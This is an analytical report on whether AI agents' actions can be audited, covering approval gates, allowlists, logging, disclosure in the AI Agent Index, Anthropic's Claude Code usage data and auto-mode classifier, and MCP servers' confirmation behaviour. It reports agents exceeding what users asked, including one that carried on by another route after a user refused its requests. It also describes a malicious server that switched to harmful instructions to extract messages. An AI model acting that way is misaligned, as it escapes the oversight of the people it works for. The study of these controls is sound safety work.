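On approvals, the count by Majeed and colleagues supports the pessimists better than their own scan does. In the 62.8% of applications without an approval gate, the host has no approvals to record, so an auditor could not use its records to confirm that an employee had approved a particular email. The other 37.2% may not all have such records either, because a host can show an approval dialog without recording the answer. Majeed and colleagues coded logs and gates separately, so nobody knows how many hosts log the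 person's choice.

Security officials take a position between the two. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns that many implementations either omit logging or record only minimal operational metadata. The claim that many omit logging is hard to reconcile with the 90.8% figure, though the agency gives no count and is also writing about servers. The claim about minimal metadata closely fits the logging criterion. The agency wants logs that let an investigator trace a sequence of actions across sessions, which requires far more than one INFO message.

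### Allowed lists as a substitute for prompts

If lists can substitute for approval gates, then the 40.0% of applications with a log and a list have reasonable controls, and the 37.2% figure is less alarming. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey, sorts the controls in agent products and finds that only runtime approval pauses the agent for a human decision. The argument for accepting lists instead is that this pause often achieves very little.

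The best evidence for this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

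Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. But the decline over a session is what one would expect if people stop reading the prompts.

Users also turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had enabled automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script contains.

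An allowed list doesn't depend on anyone's attention. If the administrator has disabled the email tool, the agent cannot send through it, even if an attacker's hidden instruction tells it to. A list also lets one person who understands the risks decide for a whole firm. For tools that only read public information, or that the firm never needs, an approval prompt at every call seems to add little.

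The problem arises with tools that the firm needs but that can also do harm. A list like those in the study settles whether the agent may use the email tool at all, but it doesn't separate routine reports from confidential ones. The leaked document went out through a tool that the firm had good reason to enable. Software practitioners recognise this problem. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and concluded that permission systems should distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, as an "always allow" button does, because the user may simply be tired.

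Lists of approved servers can also go out of date, because the NSA notes that an approved server can often change its capabilities or its access to data without renewed approval from the user. In one demonstration it describes, a malicious server showed harmless instructions when the user installed it, then switched to harmful ones after its second use to extract WhatsApp messages. A list that identifies servers only by name would not have blocked this.

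People also write allowlists too broadly. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules, such as one that permits any Python command, allow almost anything. The company's automated mode ignores such rules because they would let commands bypass its classifier.

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending,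 sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. For a third group, a model reviewed the actions and referred the doubtful ones to the participant.

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action. This is weak evidence against deciding in advance, because most participants with rules hadn't done so. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group did so because a participant approved them when asked.

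The few firm rules that participants wrote blocked 31 of the 46 overreach actions they applied to (67%), while participants who had chosen "ask" denied only 33% of the overreach actions they then saw. The people who wrote firm rules may have been more cautious to begin with, and 46 actions from a group of 35 people is a small sample. Still, the experiment is better evidence that people avoid setting firm rules than that such rules fail.

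Approval prompts seem to work tolerably when they are few and readable, which complicates the case against them. In Yan's other group, people who had to approve or refuse every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. Anthropic's testers saw technical commands, only one of which was dangerous.

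Some products reduce the number of approval requests by asking the user to approve a plan instead of each step. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users are evidently reading the plans, though they may be rejecting them more often for bad engineering than for danger.

It is sensible for the firm to use a list to remove tools it doesn't need and to require approval for the few that send, delete or pay. The 32.3% of applications with all three controls may allow this, although Majeed and colleagues did not record which tools required approval. A list alone is a fair substitute for approval prompts on low-risk tools, but a poor one for email.

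A list of enabled servers is also weaker evidence than a gate that logs its answers. The gate's log can show who approved a given email, while the list can at best show who enabled the email server and when. An auditor also has to find the list first. Majeed and colleagues report that 85.2% of applications keep their server settings in a file, but only 30.7% of those use the most common file name, `mcp.json`. Such a file usually holds only the current settings, so if the administrator switches the email server off after the complaint arrives, the file no longer shows that it was on when the document was sent.

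## The view that developers disclose too little to be held to account

Majeed and colleagues could classify host applications because the code was public. For closed commercial products, researchers must rely on what the developers publish. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for the 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index in *Documenting Technical and Safety Features of Deployed Agentic AI Systems*. Of the 30 prominent agents they examined, 23 were fully closed. They looked for public information on eight safety topics for each agent and found none for 135 of the 240 entries. They conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough and that structured requirements may be necessary.

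The Index is good evidence of how little a customer or an injured third party can check from outside, but much weaker evidence of which controls the products contain. Most of the 135 blank entries concern matters other than logs and approvals.

### From 67 systems to 30 products

The first edition, by Casper and colleagues, described 67 systems as they stood on 31 December 2024, with 33 fields for each. Developers were fairly open about how their systems worked, with 70.1% releasing documentation and 49.3% releasing code, but only 7.5% had published internal safety evaluations and 9% external ones. Casper and colleagues chose not to turn the results into scorecards, partly because developers might "game" an index by disclosing selectively.

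The 2025 edition covers fewer products in more depth, as they stood on 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues used language models with web search to find 95 candidates, then applied three sets of criteria.

| Criteria | What a product needed |
| --- | --- |
| Agency (all four) | Works with little human oversight; pursues high-level goals, making at least three tool calls by itself; has write access to a computer and chooses its tools; copes with loosely specified and varied tasks |
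| Impact (at least one) | 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars; a developer worth at least $1 billion; a developer in a recognised group, such as the Frontier Model Forum |
| Practicality (all three) | Publicly available; usable with little set-up; general-purpose |

The 30 products that passed include 12 chat applications, such as Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, and five browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet. The other 13 are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, that firms use to build their own agents.

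Each product has 45 fields, which makes 1,350 entries. Seven of the researchers divided the work by field, so the same person judged approval rules, for example, for all 30 products. At least one other annotator reviewed each entry, and the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. They also had GPT-5.2 search for errors and checked its suggestions by hand. They read manuals, help pages and security documents, watched demonstrations and opened accounts where they could. They did not test how any agent behaved, and for open-source agents they read the documentation but not the code.

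The researchers then sent the draft entries to the companies and gave them four weeks, from 12 December to 11 January, to correct mistakes. Only 23% responded, and only 4 of 30 gave substantive comments. Some of the non-responses were probably due to the year-end holidays. The response rate for the first edition was 36%, and Staufer and colleagues attribute the difference to the academic groups in that sample, which answered more often.

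In the first edition of the AI Agent Index, 19.4% of systems had a published safety policy, and in the second, 15 of 30 products referred to a safety framework. These figures don't establish a trend, because the second edition selected for large companies and popular products, and according to the Index's *Further Details*, only nine fields carried over unchanged.

### What a blank entry means

Staufer and colleagues recorded "None found" where they found no public information about a feature and "None" where they confirmed that it was absent. The first edition had recorded either "None" or "Unknown" wherever information was unavailable, so readers could not tell a missing control from an undisclosed one.

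Suppose ten vendors sell email agents. Three describe their logs publicly, one states that it keeps none, and six publish nothing about logging. The share of vendors that keep logs could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. A researcher could correctly report that 60% disclose nothing about logging, but would be wrong to count those vendors as keeping no logs and report that 70% keep none.

The figure of 135 out of 240 (56%) is a count of missing information, so it doesn't show that 56% of the safety measures are missing. The share of missing information is 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight topics. Moonshot AI and Manus had information on one topic each.

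The topics limit what the total can show about auditability. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists them as guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a restricted environment), risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. None of these covers whether a product keeps an audit record, holds a tool call for approval or checks where a tool came from. A vendor could publish something on all eight, and the firm in the email case might still be unable to establish who approved the document.

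The entry for known incidents is also an odd measure of disclosure, since a product may have had no incidents to report. Staufer and colleagues found incidents or reported concerns for eight products. Even if the entries for the other 22 are all among the 135 blanks, removing the incident field would leave 113 of 210 entries blank, or 54%. The overall finding therefore holds, but the ranking of the agent categories is less certain. In February 2026 the University of Cambridge said browser agents were missing the most safety information, at 64%, followed by enterprise agents at 63%. The May revision of the paper reversed that order. With only five browser agents, a single entry changes their rate by 2.5 percentage points.

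The number of blanks across all 1,350 entries also rose from 198 to 227 between the two versions. The cutoff date did not change, so the increase reflects the researchers' revisions, not changes in the products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* has since appeared in the proceedings of ACM FAccT 2026, a peer-reviewed conference. In late August 2026, the AI Agent Index website listed the same 30 products and 45 fields.

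### Traces, approvals and identification

The entries more directly relevant to auditability are elsewhere in the Index, under autonomy and control and under interaction with other systems.

| What the public information showed | Products, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| Detailed action traces with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
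| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A stable network name and published address ranges | 7 |
| Cryptographically signed web requests | 1 |

The figure of ten products out of 30 is not directly comparable with the 90.8% of open-source hosts that log something, because Majeed and colleagues looked for a line of output in the code, whereas Staufer and colleagues recorded what a user can see of the agent's actions. The second definition counts a live display as well as a recording, so some of the ten may show a full trace that nobody can retrieve a day later. The category also combines actions with reasoning. A product that stored every tool call but hid the model's reasoning would suit an auditor of the email well, yet it would fit neither of the first two rows. Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs of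 many enterprise agents.

Usage monitoring is even less like an audit record. Claude Code's entry in that field lists only the user's ability to see how much context (the text the model is working with) the session has used.

Approval rules vary with the kind of product and the risk of the action. Three command-line agents ask before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five products have a "watch mode" that lets the user follow critical actions as they happen. ChatGPT Agent asks before a checkout, while Comet carries on once the user has given it a task and gives the user no easy way to step in. The document leak involved neither a login nor a payment, so a browser agent that asked only at those points could have sent the document without asking the user.

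On six of the enterprise platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and IBM watsonx, a deployed agent can start when an email arrives or a database changes and run with no person involved.

Some of these entries are already out of date. The Index records that Claude Code asks permission to run commands and edit files, but Anthropic has since made its automated mode the default.

Stop controls are more common, though they add less to accountability. Four products that act autonomously have no documented way to stop them: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, the customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. A stop button is useful during an hour-long task, but an email is sent before anyone can press it. The button also leaves no evidence that anyone approved the email.

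Staufer and colleagues examined what a website can use to identify a visiting agent. The developers of seven products publish both a stable user-agent string (the name software gives when it requests a page) and the network addresses the product uses. A website needs both, because any program can copy a name. Anthropic publishes names for its web agents but no fixed address ranges, so even the best-documented product in the Index provides only the name. Six products use names resembling Chrome's, together with home or local addresses, so their visits look like ordinary human traffic in a website's log.

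ChatGPT Agent is the only product that signs its web requests. A website can check the digital signature against a key that OpenAI has published to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. The signature doesn't identify the employee who gave the instruction, so the firm would still need its own records for that.

### Whether silence should count against a developer

People can rely on a control only if they know it exists. A firm choosing between two email agents cannot pick the one with better logs if neither vendor describes its logs, and the recipient of a leaked document cannot ask for a record that no one has mentioned. Staufer also argues, in the University of Cambridge's statement, that developers rely on documents about the underlying language model, even though critical behaviour comes from the agent's own planning, tools, memory and policies. Developers had published safety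 evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 products with the highest levels of autonomy.

Vendors can reasonably reply that a company may log every action and describe the logs to customers under contract without putting anything on its website. Staufer and colleagues accept that they may have missed internal practices. They make the same allowance for Chinese developers, who had published a safety framework for only one of their five products. The reply is strongest for enterprise products. These have the largest share of blank safety entries, but their developers tend to define safety as compliance and data security, and may focus on certification instead. All but five of the 30 products had a documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2, under which an outside auditor examines a service company's controls. But the public still can't learn from a SOC 2 certificate whether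 an agent's log has a field for the approver's name.

A published control may also not work as described. The Index entry for Claude Code records Anthropic's statement that its web agents respect websites' instructions not to crawl them, along with site operators' reports of periods when the crawlers appeared to ignore such instructions. The annotators could include this conflict because other people had written about it. Where nobody has, the entry relies on the vendor's description, so the counts could overstate working controls as well as understate them.

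How much nondisclosure matters depends on who needs the information. A large customer can ask for the log format before signing, and may get it. The recipient of the leaked document has no contract with the vendor and no way to ask in advance. The pessimistic view is right for people in that position, even if every vendor that discloses nothing keeps excellent logs. But it is unsupported as an estimate of how many vendors keep such logs.

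### Divided responsibility in HubSpot Breeze

Even full disclosure by an enterprise platform's vendor would give only part of the answer. HubSpot sells customer-management software, and its Breeze product lets firms build agents by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues describe the resulting agent as a joint product of the platform and the business customer, where neither fully controls or sees what the other contributed. If the firm in the email case had built its agent this way, responsibility would divide roughly as follows.

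| Matter | HubSpot | The firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | Requires it by default | Decides whether each action needs it |
| Model | Selects an OpenAI model automatically | Cannot inspect how the model behaves |
| Limits on the agent | Provides tool permissions and user roles | Sets them, and writes the agent's instructions |
| Telling recipients that they are dealing with an AI | Enterprise platforms generally leave this to the customer | Has to decide whether and how |

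HubSpot's developer reference confirms that, by default, a user must review a tool's action before it runs. But agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval, and HubSpot's *Meet Agent Hub and Agent Builder* lists scheduled times and changes to a contact's record among the possible triggers. Suppose the firm set its agent to email a report whenever a customer's record changed. HubSpot could truthfully state that it requires approval by default, even if nobody had approved the report. To tell whether approval was required, an outsider would need to see the firm's configuration on that day, which no index of products contains.

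HubSpot's public documentation has also changed since the Index's cutoff. HubSpot's *Run agents and review output in the agent inbox*, last updated in July 2026, describes a beta feature that lists each run with its status, the user who triggered it, the reasoning steps and the sources. Runs waiting for a person appear as "needs approval", and users can export the output as a PDF for record keeping. The page doesn't show whether HubSpot already kept such records in December 2025 without describing them or began keeping them later. An index built from public documents would show the same improvement either way.

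Other companies would hold some of the records. When an agent calls an outside developer's tool, HubSpot sends the developer a signature for validating the request, along with details of the account, user and agent. An email provider that stored those details could connect the message to a person. HubSpot's command-line tool for agents logs destructive operations, but the log is local, so the firm using the tool would have to preserve it.

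HubSpot's description of the inbox includes the user who triggered a run but no field for the person who approved a tool. In the email case, if one employee started the agent and another allowed the email, the documented fields would still not show who allowed it. For an Auditability Card of the kind that Nian and colleagues propose, HubSpot would therefore need to describe the fields it records, and the firm would need to describe the settings it chose.

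According to PPC Land's *HubSpot agent cuts 350 hours a year for Ignite Reading*, HubSpot committed in May 2026 to the principle that its customers should have a clear view of any connected agent's access and activity. The recipient of the leaked document may not be a HubSpot customer. In that case, they would have to ask the firm, which could hand over only the records that HubSpot made available and the firm had kept.

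## The view that oversight should be judged from how agents are used

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines oversight through records of use. Vendor manuals and host source code don't show whether anyone reads an approval prompt before answering it. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, even though only 37.2% of open-source hosts have an approval gate. Anthropic argues that people can oversee an agent without approving each action, as long as they can see what it is doing and step in when it matters.

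The evidence partly supports this view. People approve prompts so readily that an approval step often adds little protection. But the usage data don't show that anyone was watching when an agent did something irreversible, and a person who watches without stepping in leaves no record for an auditor to check.

### How Anthropic classified the calls

The study uses data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Anthropic's language model, Claude. The API data covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests into one session, so the researchers analysed each tool call on its own. In Claude Code they could follow whole sessions, but nearly all the work there is programming.

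Claude classified each API call by reading the context sent with it, including the customer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. It judged the agent's safeguards, human involvement and whether the action could be reversed, and scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so they checked the classifications against internal data where possible.

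| What Claude looked for | Share of calls | What could count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one safeguard | 80% | Restricted permissions, or a requirement for human approval |
| A person in the loop | 73% | Involvement "in some way", not necessarily approval of that call |
| An irreversible action | 0.8% | Sending an email to a customer, for example |

Restricted permissions resemble an allowed list, so an agent can count towards the 80% without ever consulting a person. The 73% also covers much more than approval. In a manual check, Anthropic found that Claude's labels of no human involvement were nearly always right, but that it sometimes labelled human involvement where there was none. For instance, an agent that sorts customer complaints handles text that people wrote, but those people aren't supervising it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound.

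That bound applies only to what Anthropic can see in the request. In the email case, Anthropic would not know if an employee checked every message in the mail provider's outbox, or if the firm's mail gateway had a rule blocking confidential attachments. The classifier's mistakes raise the human-involvement figure and Anthropic's limited view lowers it, but the post doesn't estimate the size of either error.

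### The calls that matter most

The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, and the email with the leaked document would have been one of them. An approval gate is most useful for these calls, but Anthropic's post doesn't break them down by human involvement. About 27% of all calls had no visible person in the loop, which is more than 30 times the number of irreversible calls, so any share of the irreversible calls, from none to all, could have gone out unsupervised.

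Counting by call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls per task. Suppose one programmer supervises a coding agent through 200 file edits while the firm's email agent completes 50 runs of four calls each with nobody watching. A person is involved in half of the 400 calls but only one of the 51 tasks. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, and software engineering accounts for nearly 50% of the calls in its sample.

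The risk scores have a similar weakness because the researchers averaged them across clusters of similar calls. One cluster, in which agents automatically send meeting reminders to participants, scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. The low risk score seems right for a typical reminder, but a single reminder with the wrong attachment could do as much damage as the firm's email. Several of the riskiest clusters were probably security tests, which the researchers could not distinguish from real deployments.

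Human involvement also fell as tasks became harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, to 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users, who delegate more, may also give agents harder tasks.

### Interrupting instead of approving

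In the Claude Code data, more experienced users turned on full automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted Claude more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. The more experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

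Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Claude also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Requests for approval or confirmation make up 11% of its stops. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather policymakers ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene.

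This is a reasonable account of how programmers work, but the interruption rate is weak evidence that they are guarding against harm. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Someone who interrupts to steer the work in these ways is paying attention at that moment, but might not have spotted a confidential attachment.

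The comparison between new and experienced users is also hard to interpret. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published in mid-February 2026, so a user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have been more willing to delegate from the start. If so, the rise in automatic approval partly reflects who kept using the agent rather than what they learned. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

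It is also unclear whether the habit transfers to other work. As Anthropic points out, programmers can test code and compare versions before releasing it, and this makes it unusually easy to supervise an agent from a distance. The employee in the email case had no similar way to catch mistakes before they took effect.

Anthropic's argument also doesn't address accountability. Monitoring may be better oversight than a stream of prompts, but it can leave worse evidence because, unlike an approval gate, it doesn't record who allowed an action. If the firm's log shows that nobody interrupted the email agent, an auditor can't tell whether the employee followed every step and was satisfied or wasn't watching.

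Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells the agents and fewer approval prompts make them more useful. But its case against requiring approval for every action doesn't depend only on its own data.

### What approval amounts to in practice

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, put the rate at 93%. The two figures may cover different users and periods, so the increase doesn't prove that people became more careless.

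Both rates leave out actions that triggered no prompt. According to the August post, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. People therefore reviewed far fewer of the agent's actions than a count of approvals would suggest.

Surveys help show how much thought people give to the approvals that remain. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. 130 of them (64%) often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, which would include a call to the email server.

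If these seven habits were independent of one another, even a rate of 21% for each would mean that about 81% of developers met the threshold for at least one. The actual figure was 64%, which suggests that the same people approve several kinds of action without careful review. The survey also found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while the kind of work explained only 2.1%. How carefully someone reads a prompt may therefore depend more on who is reading it than on what the agent is about to do.

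Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do this than those who reported none (70% versus 43%). The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

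The survey drew participants from LinkedIn and a paid research platform, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening out bots, duplicates and hurried answers, so the sample doesn't represent developers in general. Approving a familiar, harmless command without checking it closely can also be sensible. Still, 63% of these developers said they required approval or warnings before risky actions. This was the most common safeguard in the survey, and many of them apply it loosely.

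Only 41 of the 203 reported logging or auditing what their agents did. This is consistent with the finding that most open-source hosts write logs, because a host can keep a log that its user never opens. It suggests that many developers would first look at the log after something went wrong.

The permission study by Salerno and colleagues, published in October 2026, had somewhat more encouraging results. Of the 107 practitioners who answered its questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People evidently have limited attention for requests, and a product that asked only about these actions would make better use of it.

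The same study offers some support for Anthropic's account of oversight by interruption, since 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents as needed. However, 40.2% said they sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Checking this would have required a record of what the agent did next as well as a record of the refusals. Of the respondents, 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs.

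Surveys of firms add little. The best known, of 750 technology executives and practitioners in the United States and Britain in December 2025, comes from Gravitee, which sells software for managing and monitoring agents and so benefits when executives worry about them. A marketing post, *52% of your enterprise AI agents are running without a security log*, reports that 47.1% of agents are "actively monitored or secured" and treats the rest as having no logs. Gravitee's own press release (2026) says nearly the reverse, that 47% are not actively monitored and not secured, while CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) gives 53% as the mean share not "actively monitored and secured". These versions can't all be right, and the difference between "and" and "or" matters because a firm may monitor an agent without securing it. None of the wordings mentions logs or approvals.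 At most, the survey shows that executives think a large share of their agents lack some form of supervision. Even that is doubtful, because the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) describes firms that don't know what agents they have. The headline total of three million agents is extrapolated from a mean of 36.9 agents per firm and an estimated 85,250 large firms.

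### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic responded to careless approval with auto mode, in which an automated classifier makes most of the approval decisions. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview on 24 March, and it became generally available on 10 July.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another mode. Anthropic initially left it optional for large organisations on the Enterprise plan and for API customers. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an unofficial manual. Scripted sessions, agents built with Anthropic's developer kit and sessions configured for US health-privacy rules still start in manual mode.

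As Anthropic first described the system, tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without being checked by the classifier, and so do edits inside the project folder. The classifier checks all other actions, including shell commands and calls to external tools. If the firm's employee had used Claude Code to send the report, the classifier would have checked the call to the email server.

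The classifier might still have missed the problem. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the system removes the results those tools return so that hostile text in a web page or file can't influence the verdict. The agent would have read the confidential document, but the classifier would have received only the employee's request to send a report and the agent's call to attach a file. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context and explicit rules about sensitive data, which should help in some such cases.

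When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. The user gets manual prompts again only if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a similar design and says it did not want its classifier to add more approval prompts. Cursor's classifier can open files in the workspace before deciding, so it can check what a script contains.

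Claude Code's auto mode differs from the automated review that Yan tested because a person may never learn that there was a decision to make. In Yan's test, the model referred 10 of 18 actions to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task, and a person made the final decision each time.

Anthropic's main evidence for the change is its experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The published totals allow a full comparison of the testers' answers with the classifier's verdicts on the same commands:

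| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring the tester's consent as well as the classifier's would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so a human approval step on top of the classifier would have added almost nothing in this setting. This is the best evidence for judging oversight by its results rather than by whether an approval prompt exists.

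The classifier did worse on real cases. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, it let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses the developers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one case, a user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the system may be a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

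Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so differences in the work or in the flagging could account for some of the gap. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompting but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

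### What a count of approval gates now measures

Claude Code's manual mode has the kind of approval step that Majeed and colleagues looked for, so Claude Code would have passed their test on both 13 and 14 August 2026. But by the 14th, new sessions on three of its plans no longer prompted for approval by default. A study of default settings, like the one by Yao and colleagues, would have produced different results on the two days.

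A missing gate is still informative whatever users' habits are, but the presence of a gate is now much weaker evidence of oversight. In the hypothetical market of ten hosts described earlier, users saw a prompt for 20 of every 100 tool calls. At Claude Code's approval rate, they would refuse fewer than one of those 100 calls. If a classifier screened the calls first, users would see far fewer than 20 prompts.

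Usage data could show what share of irreversible calls people, standing rules and classifiers each allowed, which would be a better measure than the number of gates. Hosts would have to record which of the three allowed each call. Suppose the firm requires an employee to approve every report before it is emailed, but the log contains only the word "allowed" beside the email. If the host was running in auto mode, the classifier probably allowed the email, but the log entry would be the same if the employee had approved it.

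## Whether the host or the server asks a person before a destructive tool call

Only 37.2% of open-source hosts have an approval gate. Yao and colleagues examined both hosts and MCP servers and found that servers rarely ask for confirmation themselves. The firm's email server, for example, could show the employee the recipient and the attachment before sending, even if the host forwarded every call without a prompt. Because servers rarely do this, whether a person gets to refuse a destructive call depends almost entirely on the host, and most popular open-source hosts don't ask by default. The study is strong evidence about default settings, but it can't show what share of real calls run without approval.

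### The host's prompt and the server's question

A server can use a feature called elicitation to send a question, which the host shows to the user. The host then repeats the tool call with the answer attached.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three answers: "accept", "decline" and "cancel". "Cancel" covers both a user closing the dialog and a page failing to load, so it doesn't prove that a person refused.

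Elicitation can leave better evidence than a host's prompt because the answer reaches the server, and both host and server can log it. The specification requires servers to tie each question to a client and a user. It also recommends a safeguard against reusing approval for one email to send another. But an "accept" response doesn't prove that a person clicked a button, because Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* lets the host gather the answer "from the user or other sources".

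A host that supports elicitation must declare this on every request, and a server must not send a question to a host that hasn't. Yao and colleagues point out that the specification doesn't settle whether the server should then go ahead or refuse. The July 2026 revision partly answers this, since Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a server to return an error if handling a request requires a capability that the host hasn't declared. But the server's developer decides whether confirmation is required or merely desirable, so a server that goes ahead without confirmation when it can't ask arguably still conforms.

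One server for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, lets a call that needs confirmation proceed by default when elicitation is unavailable. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but most of the hosts in the study do not gate them.

### How often servers ask

Yao and colleagues started with 29,242 GitHub repositories listed in the official MCP registry. They narrowed these to 17,554 public repositories in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript, then took the 200 with the most stars and a random 800 of the rest. They read the servers' code without running it.

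The researchers call a tool destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages such as emails, move money or run arbitrary commands. A rule-based program extracted 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, for example because the name contained "delete" or "send". Two language models from different companies labelled a sample of 366 flagged tools, and a third model settled their disagreements. The researchers used the 269 tools labelled destructive to estimate what servers do by default.

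| Server's default behaviour | Estimated share of destructive tools |
| --- | --- |
| Runs the tool, with no confirmation and no "destructive" label | 70% |
| Runs the tool, but labels it "destructive" for the host | 20% |
| Without a person's answer, runs the tool if the model supplies a confirmation value | 8.9% |
| Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs the tool | 0.2% |
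| Refuses unless a person has approved | 0.5% |

A confirmation value is an argument such as `confirm=true`. The model fills it in like any other argument, so requiring it doesn't make the host or server ask a person.

The labels seem reliable. Two human annotators checked 60 tools and agreed with the models' labels for the type of confirmation on 58. Where the annotators and the models disagreed about whether a tool was destructive, the models had always mislabeled reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

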